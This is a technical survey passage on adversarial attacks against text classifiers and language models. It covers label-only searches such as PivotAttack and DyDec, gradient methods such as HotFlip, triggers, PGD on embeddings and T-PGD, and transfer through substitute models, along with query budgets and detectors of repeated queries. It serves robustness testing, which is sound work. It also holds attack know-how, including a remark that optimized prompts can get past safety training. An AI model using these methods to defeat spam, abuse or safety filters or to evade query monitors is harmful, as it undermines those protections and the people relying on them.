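A label-only attack can also start from the original text if it has a substitute for the missing probabilities. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) gets one by classifying parts of the text separately. Suppose a review reads "The plot is slow. The acting is truly wonderful." The classifier labels the first sentence negative, the second positive and the whole review positive. If replacing "wonderful" with a synonym makes the second sentence negative on its own, this counts as progress even if the label of the whole review stays the same.

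For longer reviews, the attack also joins sentences with opposite labels into combinations whose overall label is easier to change. With these combinations, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy on short reviews to about 42 percent, compared with 75 percent without them. But the number of possible combinations can double with each added sentence, and attacks on long reviews took more than 1,500 queries on average.

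Saxena tested the attack on Google Cloud's sentiment service. The service returned confidence scores, but the attack ignored them to imitate applications that hide such scores. The service's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 76.4 to 16.7 percent. The attack averaged about 110 to 127 queries per text, depending on how strictly it checked grammar. In one example, changing "strange and beautiful film" to "strange and resplendent film" turned the label from positive to negative.

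The service was vulnerable in 2020 even to an attacker who saw only labels. Saxena's label-only attack succeeded on about 78 percent of the reviews and changed 10.2 percent of the words. An older attack that also used the scores succeeded on 86.9 percent and changed 3.8 percent of the words. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the missing scores may not explain the whole difference.

### PivotAttack

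*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, March 2026) also starts from the original text. It looks for a small group of words, called the pivot set, for which the label usually stays the same when they are kept and other words are randomly altered. The attack then targets the words in this set for replacement. In one of the paper's examples, the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the pivot set is "great" and "character".

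The attack sends several altered versions of the text to the model and estimates how often the label stays the same. If four out of five keep the label, the estimate is 0.8. This turns yes-or-no answers into a rough score, but with five samples the standard error is about 0.18. A bandit algorithm chooses where to sample next, sending more queries to the most promising groups. It may use up to 80 of the 100 queries in the budget, leaving as few as 20 for trying synonyms.

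With the paper's settings, the algorithm guarantees only a 15 percent chance that the chosen group's true score is within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is nearly meaningless. For one classifier, choosing the pivot set at random lowered the success rate on short movie reviews only from 50.6 to 46 percent, so the search for pivot words helps, but most of the attack's success doesn't depend on it.

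The table shows each model's accuracy on the original texts, followed by PivotAttack's success rate with 100 queries. A zero-shot model classifies from instructions, without training on the task.

| Target | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews | Yahoo questions, ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0% / 47.5% | 96.5% / 9.7% | 79.1% / 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B, zero-shot | 71.5% / 62.2% | 81.7% / 39.8% | 19.6% / 88.7% |
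| Qwen2.5 1.5B, zero-shot | 79.7% / 44.1% | 89.0% / 16.1% | 23.7% / 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on the task | 97.0% / 32.1% | 98.3% / 3.9% | 64.0% / 46.2% |

The 93.5 percent for Qwen2.5 is less impressive than it looks, because the model answered only 23.7 percent of the questions correctly before the attack. That left about 237 correct answers out of 1,000 to flip, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. Liang and colleagues also left out texts that the language models refused to classify. The results for film reviews are more informative because accuracy started much higher. Both language models are small, so the results may not carry over to today's leading models.

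### Language models that rewrite the text

The attacks described so far replace one word at a time. Sultana and colleagues instead used a language model to rewrite whole messages, and tested them on zero-shot classifiers of spam, fake news and abusive language. The attacker sees only the target's label, not its probabilities or weights. After each failed attempt, the rewriting model receives feedback on whether the label changed and whether another model rated the meaning close enough to the original. It then tries again, for up to eight rounds of feedback. A more elaborate version, DyDec, also prompts a language model to guess from the text why the target gave its answer, and uses this explanation to plan the next attempt.

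With GPT-4o as the target, DyDec flipped the label of 51.5 percent of spam text messages and 65.5 percent of false news statements. The simpler version, StaDec, flipped 25.3 and 63.1 percent. With Llama-3-70B, DyDec's rates were 63.5 and 100 percent. In these tests, the target model also did the rewriting. When GPT-4o rewrote the text and Llama-3-70B was the target, the rates were 53.1 and 60.9 percent.

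Many of these texts may not be adversarial examples. Sultana and colleagues found that rewritten spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and that some rewritten news statements placed the claim in a fictional scenario. If a message no longer contains what made it spam, the classifier's new label may be correct. Some of StaDec's texts kept only fragments of the original, but the Llama model that checked similarity still gave them high scores. The success rates are therefore upper limits on the share of real errors.

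*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attacks language models by replacing words, without seeing the model's probabilities. Like TextHoaxer, it starts from a random text that gets the wrong label. It records which positions have produced wrong labels and uses this record, with scores for meaning and fluency, to choose which new versions to send to the model. It can also return to a word it has already replaced, which a greedy search usually can't do.

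With only 50 queries per short film review, the attack succeeded on 89.6 percent of reviews with Llama 2 7B and on 71.7 percent with a model that Guo and colleagues call GPT-4o. It changed 14.9 percent of the words for Llama and 19.8 percent for the OpenAI model. The paper's identifier for the OpenAI model belongs to a text-to-speech variant, so it is unclear which model they tested.

The attacks differ in where they start and what they learn from each answer:

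| Attack | Starting text | What the attacker sees | How the attack uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Original | Probability of each label | Ranks words and compares synonyms |
| TextDecepter | Original | Label | Classifies sentences and combinations separately |
| TextHoaxer | Random text with a wrong label | Label | Checks that a more similar text still gets a wrong label |
| PivotAttack | Original | Label | Counts how often the label survives random changes |
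| LBA | Random text with a wrong label | Label | Records which positions produce wrong labels |
| DyDec | Original | Label | Gives a language model feedback for the next rewrite |

### Query budgets and cost

A query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may make for one text. Guo and colleagues gave several attacks on BERT the same budgets, and counted the queries used to find the random start. The results for short film reviews show how much the budget can affect a comparison:

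| Budget | TextFooler: success rate | TextFooler: words changed | LBA: success rate | LBA: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 queries | 13.7% | 11.4% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| 100 queries | 51.9% | 13.9% | 93.6% | 12.4% |
| 150 queries | 73.2% | 14.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |

TextFooler does badly with 50 queries because, on a 20-word review, it uses about 21 of them to run the model on the original and on a copy with each word deleted. The remaining 29 may not be enough to try every synonym of even one word. A tester who used only 50 queries would find few errors and might wrongly conclude that BERT was robust. Testers should report the success rate at several budgets.

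LBA's success rate of 93.6 percent in the 100-query test also needs a correction. Ten volunteers labeled 50 of the reviews it changed in that test, and on average gave only 70.4 percent of them the original label. If that share held for all its successes, LBA would have produced a valid adversarial example for about 66 percent of the reviews. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the volunteers agreed with the labels of the unchanged reviews, so some of the gap may be disagreement that the attack did not cause.

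Here too, the measured success rate depends on the size of the edits as well as the query budget. On Yelp reviews, Liang and colleagues measured a success rate of 5.8 percent for TextHoaxer against BERT, while Guo and colleagues measured 97.1 percent. The budgets were 100 and 200 queries, and the successful attacks changed an average of 3.4 percent of the words in one study and 17.2 percent in the other.

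Queries also cost money. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews with TextFooler would take about 1.1 million queries at the average Jin and colleagues measured. This is cheap on a tester's own hardware but may be expensive on a commercial service. DyDec sends the target only a few queries per text, but each round also calls other language models. Sultana and colleagues paid an average of 7 cents per text for DyDec with GPT-4o and 1.5 cents for StaDec. If a tester cuts costs by using fewer texts, the success rate becomes less precise, while using fewer queries per text makes the test easier for the model to pass.

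### Random outputs

Random variation in a language model's answers is a bigger problem for a search than for a fixed edit. A search sends many versions of a text and stops at the first wrong answer, so it may stop at an accidental one. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 2 percent of the time whatever the edit. If a search sends 40 versions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

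1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

More than half of the attacks would appear to succeed although no edit had any effect.

The tester can send the final text again, for example five times, and count a success only if at least three answers are wrong. If the model has a 2 percent error rate, this would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. The tester should also resend the original text to confirm that the model usually gets it right. These extra queries should not guide the search and should be reported separately.

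Label-only attacks that work backward are especially prone to this problem. They bring the text as close as possible to the point where the label changes, where the two labels are nearly equally probable. A model that samples its answers will often label such a text correctly on the next try. Guo and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 for the two open-weight language models they tested, which leaves some randomness, so this could have affected some of their results.

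### When the interface hides the probabilities

The model version and output format can determine whether a score-based search is possible. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, but reports getting some from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer received log probabilities with ordinary output, but an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the supported parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

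Attack success may drop after an update only because the interface stopped returning probabilities and the tester had to use a weaker search. To find out whether the model itself improved, the tester can run the same label-only attack on both versions.

If the model's answers are random, a tester can also estimate a hidden probability by repeating a query, but this is expensive. In the example, deleting "truly" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.86. To make this difference twice as large as its standard error, the tester would need about

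(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.14) / 0.02² ≈ 526

queries for each of the two texts. TextFooler gets the same information from one query for each text when the interface returns probabilities.

A provider can also slightly alter the probabilities it returns so that they send a search in the wrong direction, while leaving almost every label unchanged. Score-based attacks would then fail more often, but attacks that use only labels would be largely unaffected. Testing with both kinds helps show whether the model is robust or the scores are misleading.

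### Detecting near-identical queries

The 41 queries for the ten-word review are close copies of one another. Most ordinary users don't send dozens of versions of the same sentence, so a provider can look for this pattern. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) built a detector for attacks on image classifiers. It converts each query into a fingerprint, which is a set of short codes, and compares it with earlier fingerprints. Similar inputs share many codes, so a close match suggests an attack. The attacks tested usually needed thousands of queries, and the detector flagged most of them after two to six.

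The 2022 version of *Blacklight* extends the method to text. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports a test on 100 texts in which the detector cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 100 to 0 percent. The paper also shows that attackers who adapt to such detectors can often defeat them on images.

Detectors also flag some honest users, such as someone who corrects a typo and resubmits a message. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyze this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. A detector that flags queries even when they are less similar to earlier ones catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reduces false alarms by also tracking how the model's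 probabilities change from one query to the next. Against four attacks developed for images, its method detected up to 100 percent of adversarial queries with a false positive rate of at most 6 percent. That rate could still be too high for a busy service, where nearly all queries come from honest users.

A detector that looks for series of similar queries can stop a search without making the classifier more accurate. It would miss an adversarial review that someone found on another system and sent only once. Testers should therefore turn the detector off to measure the classifier's own weaknesses, and leave it on to measure how well the whole service resists a search. A sensitive detector could also interfere with a fixed-edit test, which sends two similar versions of every text.

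## Searching with the model's gradients

An attacker who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer, where no provider limits or monitors the queries. They can also compute the gradient and use it to estimate the effect of every possible word replacement at once. TextFooler, which doesn't use gradients, needs a separate query for each synonym it compares.

### How HotFlip ranks replacements

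Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method in *HotFlip*. The attack works in four steps:

1. Run the text through the model and compute the loss. This is the forward pass.
2. Work back through the layers to get the gradient of the loss at each position in the text. This is the backward pass.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the loss.
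4. Make the replacement with the highest estimate and run the new text through the model. If the label is still right, start again from the new text.

The estimate in step 3 comes from the approximation L(e + δ) ≈ L(e) + g · δ. Replacing word a with word b moves the embedding at that position from e_a to e_b, so

estimated rise in loss = g · (e_b − e_a).

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the gradient at "wonderful" is (0.8, −0.5) and the word's embedding is (0.2, 0.1). The candidates are "superb" at (1.0, −0.4) and "marvelous" at (−0.3, 0.6).

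superb: 0.8 × (1.0 − 0.2) − 0.5 × (−0.4 − 0.1) = 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89

marvelous: 0.8 × (−0.3 − 0.2) − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = −0.40 − 0.25 = −0.65

HotFlip would choose "superb", which would raise the review's loss from 0.11 to an estimated 1.00. At that loss, the model would give "positive" a probability of 0.37 and mislabel the review.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the ten-word review has 299,990 possible single replacements. One backward pass supplies the gradients needed to score all of them, and the scoring itself takes only multiplication and addition. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) note that scoring the whole vocabulary for one position this way took less computation than a forward pass for every model they considered.

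HotFlip uses beam search to make several replacements. At each step, it keeps a fixed number of the most promising texts, computes a new gradient for each, and makes one more replacement in each. With a beam of 10 texts and three replacements, this takes at most about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every option at every step would take about 9 million forward passes.

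The original attack mostly replaced characters, but it could also insert or delete them. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word to the right, so HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of character replacements. It scales down the estimate for a longer series, which would otherwise be higher just because the series changes more characters.

### What HotFlip achieved

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that read news items character by character and sorted them into four topics. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for an item about the township of Soweto from "World" (57 percent confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95 percent).

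The attack could change up to 10 percent of the characters, and it could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. With beam search, it caused errors on more than 90 percent of the items, even when the researchers counted only wrong answers given with at least 90 percent confidence. When they counted wrong answers given with any confidence above 50 percent, it changed an average of 4.18 percent of the characters. The changes barely affected the median accuracy of human readers, which was 87.5 percent on the original items and 85.7 percent on the changed ones.

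HotFlip did much worse on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews under strict rules. Each new word had to be close to the old one in the embedding space and have the same part of speech. The attack could not replace very common words or swap one form of a word for another. With one or two replacements, it found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2 percent of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly.

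The much higher rate for word-level HotFlip in the *OpenAttack* comparison came from a different target and different rules.

Researchers still use the estimate for other purposes. For example, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose token changes that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy of the model.

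### Why the estimate can be wrong

The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, but replacing a word is a large jump. In the worked example, "marvelous" would by this estimate lower the loss from 0.11 to −0.54, which is impossible because cross-entropy is never negative.

The estimate for "superb" may be wrong too. A better approximation adds a term for how the slope bends:

L(e + δ) ≈ L(e) + g · δ + ½c‖δ‖²,

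where c is the curvature in the direction of δ. For "superb", ‖δ‖² is 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89. If c is −2, the extra term is −0.89, which cancels the whole predicted rise. A tenth of the way from "wonderful" to "superb", the predicted rise is 0.089 and the correction is only −0.009. The gradient is accurate there, but no word has that embedding.

Replacements also affect each other. HotFlip computes its first estimate for "truly" with "wonderful" as the next word, so the estimate may no longer hold once "wonderful" is replaced. The attack therefore computes a new gradient after each replacement.

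Many later attacks use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, then run each one through the model. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They let an attack replace up to 30 percent of the tokens in 300 passages and recorded how well GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, predicted the altered text. At each position, the attack tried the candidates with the highest estimates and kept the one that gave the highest loss, if that loss was higher than before.

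| Candidates tried at each position | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 3.92 |
| 1 | 8.91 |
| 5 | about 9.8 |
| 100 | 11.65 |

Random tokens raised the loss to 8.52, so taking the top estimate was only slightly better than choosing at random. This comparison is rough because the random tokens went only into positions where an attack with 50 candidates had found a harmful replacement. Still, most of the attack's advantage seems to come from running the candidates through the model.

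With 50 candidates, the attack beat random replacement on all six models that Chan and colleagues tested. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss was 4.48 with the attack and 3.92 with random replacement when 5 percent of the tokens could be changed, and 9.80 and 8.61 at 30 percent. These losses are not success rates for adversarial examples. The attack could use any token in the vocabulary, so most of the changed passages probably lost their meaning. The loss may also be higher partly because the inserted tokens were hard to predict.

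### One gradient step or many

An attack can compute the gradient once and use it to choose all its replacements, or it can compute a new gradient after each change. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the first method to produce training examples quickly and the slower second method to test the model. Training on these examples lowered the slower attack's success rate from 98.2 to 69.3 percent, so the classifier was still vulnerable. Its error rate on clean text fell from 8.27 to 7.65 percent.

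Wallace and colleagues repeated the process many times to find triggers, short strings of words that cause errors when placed in front of almost any text. *OpenAttack* calls this attack UAT. It starts with a meaningless string such as "the the the" and averages the gradient over a batch of reviews. It then shortlists words for each position, tests the candidates on the batch, and repeats the process with the best.

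For one film-review classifier, the search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46 percent and a ten-word trigger to 13 percent. The researchers excluded sentiment words from the search because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review could change its meaning.

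They took less care to preserve meaning in a second task, where the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence made one model answer "contradiction" for 99.4 percent of the pairs in which that sentence had originally followed from the first. But "nobody" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so some of those answers may have been reasonable.

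Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found a way to take many small steps without choosing a word at each one. Their attack, GBDA, gives every word in the vocabulary a probability at every position. The model receives the average of the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. With 0.7 on "wonderful" and 0.3 on "superb", the input at that position would be

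0.7 × (0.2, 0.1) + 0.3 × (1.0, −0.4) = (0.44, −0.05).

Probabilities can change gradually, so the attack can follow the gradient in small steps. For the ten-word review, it adjusts 300,000 numbers at once. It minimizes

attack loss + λ₁ × unnaturalness + λ₂ × difference in meaning,

where the attack loss is low when the model prefers a wrong label. Other language models provide the last two scores, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each one counts. At the end, the attack draws real words from the probabilities and tries the resulting texts until one gets a wrong label or it reaches a limit.

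GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 percent on news items and from 93.0 to 3.0 percent on long film reviews. TextFooler had lowered it to 12.5 and 13.6 percent on the same kinds of text. But GBDA is not restricted to a list of synonyms, so some of its advantage may come from looser limits rather than from the gradient.

Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the trigger's embeddings in small steps, but they found a good trigger faster using HotFlip's estimate. Their search corrected the estimate's errors by checking candidates and computing new gradients.

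### Changing the embeddings directly

An attacker with the weights can also skip the choice of words and change the embeddings themselves. In their survey, Li and colleagues class such attacks as "continuous" and attacks like HotFlip as "discrete". The usual continuous method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which comes from image research. It repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇L), −ε, ε),

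where δ is the perturbation so far, ∇L is the gradient at the current point and η is the size of a step. The clip function resets any number that has moved by more than ε.

Suppose the gradient is again (0.8, −0.5), with η = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, and its signs stay the same at every step. The first two steps give δ = (0.02, −0.02) and (0.04, −0.04). The third would give (0.06, −0.06), so PGD resets it to (0.05, −0.05). If the loss is curved, the signs can change between steps, and PGD then changes direction, which a single large step could not do.

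As with the pixels of an image, small changes add up across the review's 1,280 numbers. If the slopes have an average size of 0.02, moving every number by 0.05 raises the loss by about

0.05 × 0.02 × 1,280 = 1.28.

The loss rises from 0.11 to 1.39, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.25. The model now predicts the wrong label, although each vector may still be closest to its original word.

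In *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*, Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026) tried PGD on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their prompt listed three math scores, 91 for Marko, 88 for Milan and 62 for Dusan, and asked who had the best result. The model correctly named Marko. They then adjusted the prompt's embeddings to make the sentence "Milan got the best result" more likely, giving the most weight to the sentence's first words. The model gave exactly that answer, although the prompt's text had not changed.

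The paper gives only this example and no value for ε, so we can't tell how often the attack works or how small the change was. The example does confirm that a current type of language model can fail in the same way as an image classifier.

### Why nobody can type a perturbed embedding

The model looks up one stored vector for each token in the user's text. A perturbed vector is not among the stored ones, so no text can produce it, and an attacker has to insert it after the lookup. Miljković and colleagues suggest that a compromised program between the user and the model could do this.

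The Qwen result is evidence that the output of the layers after the lookup can change sharply when their input moves slightly in the wrong direction. The text stayed the same, so the result is not an adversarial example, and we can't tell from it whether any real word lies in that direction.

Replacing a perturbed vector with the nearest real token often destroys its effect. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimized a vector that kept models reasoning until they reached their length limit. When they converted it to the nearest token, the attack's loss typically returned to its level before optimization. The nearest token was usually too far from the optimized vector for the attack to work. Adding noise during optimization or converting to tokens at intervals did not fully solve the problem.

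To compare defenses, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one copy of their news classifier on perturbed embeddings and another on texts that HotFlip had edited. HotFlip then succeeded on 87.4 percent of items against the first copy and 69.3 percent against the second. Training on perturbed embeddings gave some protection against real edits, but much less than training on the edits themselves.

Attacks that choose tokens directly can have a milder version of this problem. A search might select "wonder" and "ful" as two tokens, but the tokenizer would turn the typed word back into the single token "wonderful". A tester should convert the chosen tokens to text, retokenize it and count only the errors that remain.

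### How T-PGD gets back to readable text

In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a language model to turn perturbed vectors into words. Their attack, T-PGD, relies on the part of BERT that learned to fill in missing words during training. This part takes the vectors from one of BERT's layers and predicts a word for each position, taking the context into account. The attack works as follows:

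1. Hide one random word of the text, so that repeated attempts explore different versions.
2. Look up the embeddings and add a small random perturbation.
3. Run the vectors through some of BERT's layers and convert the result into words.
4. If the text is new and closer in meaning to the original than earlier candidates, send it to the target model. Stop if the label is wrong, the meaning is close enough and no word has become its opposite.
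5. Otherwise, use the gradient to adjust the perturbation slightly and return to step 3.

After an unsuccessful attempt, T-PGD continues from the perturbed vectors rather than the embeddings of the words it just produced. The first few steps may all give "wonderful" again, for example, but their effects add up until the output changes to another word. Restarting from the embedding of "wonderful" each time would lose this progress.

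The attack is also designed to let BERT reconstruct the original sentence. Without this second goal, its success rate against BERT on short film reviews rose from 97 to 100 percent, but the similarity score fell from 0.92 to 0.79. When the researchers replaced the gradient with random noise of similar size, the success rate dropped to 47.5 percent. The gradient therefore contributed a lot, although random changes and BERT's word predictions still flipped almost half of the labels.

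The 97 percent figure overstates how many real errors T-PGD found. Human judges gave the original label to 92 percent of the unchanged reviews, but to only 68 percent of those changed by T-PGD and 48 percent of those changed by BERT-Attack, a score-based attack.

Yuan and colleagues argue that many small steps work better than one large one because the gradient is accurate only near the point where it is computed. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, since no attack in their main comparison uses a one-step estimate. T-PGD did do better with more steps. Against XLNet, another language model, it succeeded on 89.3 percent of reviews when limited to 500 steps and on 97.3 percent in the main test, while the average number of queries rose from 90 to 211. In all these experiments the gradients came from a substitute model, but the method works the same way with the target's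 own gradients.

### Gradient attacks on newer language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest tests of gradient attacks on classifiers. They trained language models of many sizes to classify emails, film reviews and other texts. The attack added ten tokens to the end of each text and improved those tokens over many rounds, using gradients to find possible changes and the model's loss to choose among them.

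Larger models were not always harder to attack. In the Pythia family, the attack succeeded on nearly all film reviews with the smallest model (7.6 million weights) and on fewer than 20 percent with the largest (about 12 billion). On spam, however, it succeeded more often with a model of 6.7 billion weights than with one of 124 million.

The number of rounds had a more consistent effect. Across models and tasks, the success rate rose smoothly as the attack used more computation. Testers should therefore report the number of rounds, as they would a query budget.

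On several tasks, five rounds of training on the attacked texts lowered the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. But models trained on texts with the added tokens at the end were still vulnerable when Howe and colleagues put the tokens at the beginning.

In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested a gradient-based attack on 50 general-knowledge questions. The attack added four or eight tokens after each question and optimized them for 50 steps to make the right answer less likely. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy.

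| Model | How it writes | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | One token after another | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One token after another | 0.25 |
| Dream-7B | Fills in a masked answer | 0.05 |
| LLaDA-8B | Fills in a masked answer | −0.02 |

The first two models are conventional language models, and they lost much of their accuracy. The other two are diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over several rounds. Their gradients were large but kept changing direction, so the attack may have failed because the gradients were misleading, not because the models are robust.

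The sample of 50 questions is also small. In a larger test by Yadav and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B answered 54.5 percent of the original questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 40 percent. At those rates, the attack would have only about 27 and 20 correct answers to overturn. The large effects on these two models are probably real, but the small figures for the diffusion models could come from one or two questions.

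Researchers also use gradient-optimized prompts to test safety training, and some of these prompts get past it.

### Who has white-box access

*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) calls access to gradients and embeddings an unrealistic assumption, because most applications communicate with language models only through text. The assumption is unrealistic for an outsider attacking a commercial service that keeps its weights private.

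Developers have the weights of their own models, so they can use gradients to look for weaknesses before release. An outside auditor can do the same if the developer shares the weights or provides a way to request gradients, but permission to send unlimited queries is not enough.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients, and the equipment need not be expensive. Yadav and colleagues used two consumer graphics cards for their experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. An outsider can therefore mount a white-box attack on a commercial product if they know which unmodified open-weight model it runs.

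Many companies retrain an open-weight model on their own data before they use it. An outside attacker can then compute gradients only for the original model, and has to hope that an edit found on it also works on the retrained one.

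## Searching on a substitute model

An adversarial example for one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer lets an attacker who can't see the target's weights, or even its outputs, search on a substitute model and send the target only the finished example.

Against the film-review classifier, such an attack has three steps:

1. Download a sentiment classifier or train one on public reviews. This is the substitute.
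2. Search on the substitute, with its gradients or with as many queries as necessary. Suppose it labels "The plot is slow but the performance is really terrific" negative.
3. Send this text to the target once. The attack succeeds if the target also answers "negative".

The transfer rate is the share of the substitute's adversarial examples that also fool the target, so it leaves out the texts on which the search failed. If the search fools the substitute on 80 percent of reviews and 40 percent of those examples transfer, the attack success rate against the target is roughly 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent.

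### Why models share weaknesses

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer among 63 classifiers of news and film reviews. Their baseline was the transfer rate between two copies of a model that differed only in their random starting weights. They then varied one feature of the substitute at a time. On news items, with the score-based attack PWWS, a different way of splitting text into tokens lowered the transfer rate by 29 points on average. A different architecture lowered it by 20 points, different word embeddings by 9 and a different number of layers by 7. With the synonym attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the order was the same but the differences were only 1 to 3 points.

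Tokenization probably matters because the same edit can give two models quite different inputs. One model may replace a rare synonym with a single unknown-word token, while another splits it into subwords in its vocabulary.

Transfer can also be much easier in one direction than in the other. The table shows average transfer rates for PWWS on news items. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and a CNN looks at short runs of neighboring words.

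| Substitute | Target: LSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45% | 35% | 19% |
| CNN | 34% | 44% | 17% |
| BERT family | 36% | 35% | 40% |

Attacks built on a BERT substitute worked about equally well against every type of target, while those built on an LSTM substitute worked poorly against BERT. The researchers suggest that BERT spreads its attention over more words, so changing a few of them has less effect.

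Shared training data may be an even simpler reason for transfer. In the film reviews, word counts linked "toilet" only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones. Any classifier trained on those reviews can learn this accidental association. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues chose synonyms using word counts instead of a model, and replaced up to 30 percent of the words in each text. On average, this flipped 79 percent of the film-review labels and 40 percent of the news labels. Some flips were probably justified, since one replacement they list for film reviews changes "average" to "mediocre".

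Other studies also found uneven transfer. *Adversary for Social Good* (2023) edits blog posts to hide traits such as the writer's age and gender. Its transfer rates were above 80 percent between models of the same kind. Between models of different kinds, the rate was 77 percent for one pair and 31 percent for another. According to the 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, examples built to cause any wrong answer transfer much better than those built to cause a particular one.

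### A substitute without labels

Training a substitute normally requires labeled texts. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, present an attack that needs only the texts it is going to change. Their Victim Data-based Attack works as follows:

1. A public language model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups.
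2. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the groups apart, then splits each group again and trains more classifiers, eight in total.
3. Five existing attacks, including HotFlip, run against each of the eight substitutes. This gives up to 40 edited versions of every text.
4. The attacker discards versions that lower the substitute's probability for its original answer by less than 0.35, or whose similarity to the original is below 0.85.
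5. The attacker sends the remaining version with the highest score, where

score = 3 × fall in probability + similarity.

A version with a fall of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 2.70, so it would beat one with a fall of 0.40 and a similarity of 0.98, which scores 2.18.

The two groups don't have to match the target's labels. If they roughly separate happy texts from unhappy ones, an edit that moves a text out of the happy group may also move it away from a finer label such as "joy".

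On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, the attack succeeded on 52.1 percent of texts against DistilBERT and 45.0 percent against RoBERTa. The abstract mistakenly calls the first figure an "improvement". The improvement was 6 points over the best competing attack, which reached 46.1 percent with up to 35 queries per text. GPT-4o, which classified the same sentences from a prompt, changed its answer on 35.4 percent of them.

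These figures probably overstate the number of real errors. With five grades, a near-synonym can move a sentence from "positive" to "very positive" for a human reader as well as for the model. The main comparison also has no random edits, so we can't tell how much the eight substitutes contributed.

The attack needs few texts. With five, it succeeded on 27 to 45 percent of texts, depending on the target and the dataset. When the attacker had a single text and trained the substitutes on similar public texts, the rates were 30 to 50 percent. The target's task mattered more than the number of texts. Edits to the film-review sentences worked 19.4 percent of the time against a RoBERTa model that sorted questions by type, and 85.7 percent of the time against one with 28 emotion labels. The higher rate may be because so many labels leave the model with several close alternatives.

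### Rewriting half of the text

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the target's task and has labeled data for it from another source. To attack a spam filter, for example, the attacker would train the substitute on a different collection of spam. The substitute is GPT-2 with one added layer of about 1,000 weights, and only that layer needs training.

The attack keeps the first half of the text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. Before each new token, it uses the substitute's gradient to adjust GPT-2's internal state ten times, in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely. It then combines the original and adjusted probabilities to keep the text fluent:

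p(token) ∝ p₀(token)^(1−λ) · p₁(token)^λ.

Here p₀ comes from the unchanged GPT-2 and p₁ from the adjusted one. With λ = 0 the attack would produce ordinary GPT-2 text, and with λ = 1 p₀ would have no effect. The researchers used λ = 0.97.

The target received one text per attempt. The attack succeeded on 54.6 and 43.3 percent of texts against two BERT models that detect sensitive information, but on 5.1 and 0.7 percent against two spam filters. TextFooler had a success rate of zero against all four, but it was limited to ten queries, which is rarely enough even to rank the words of a text.

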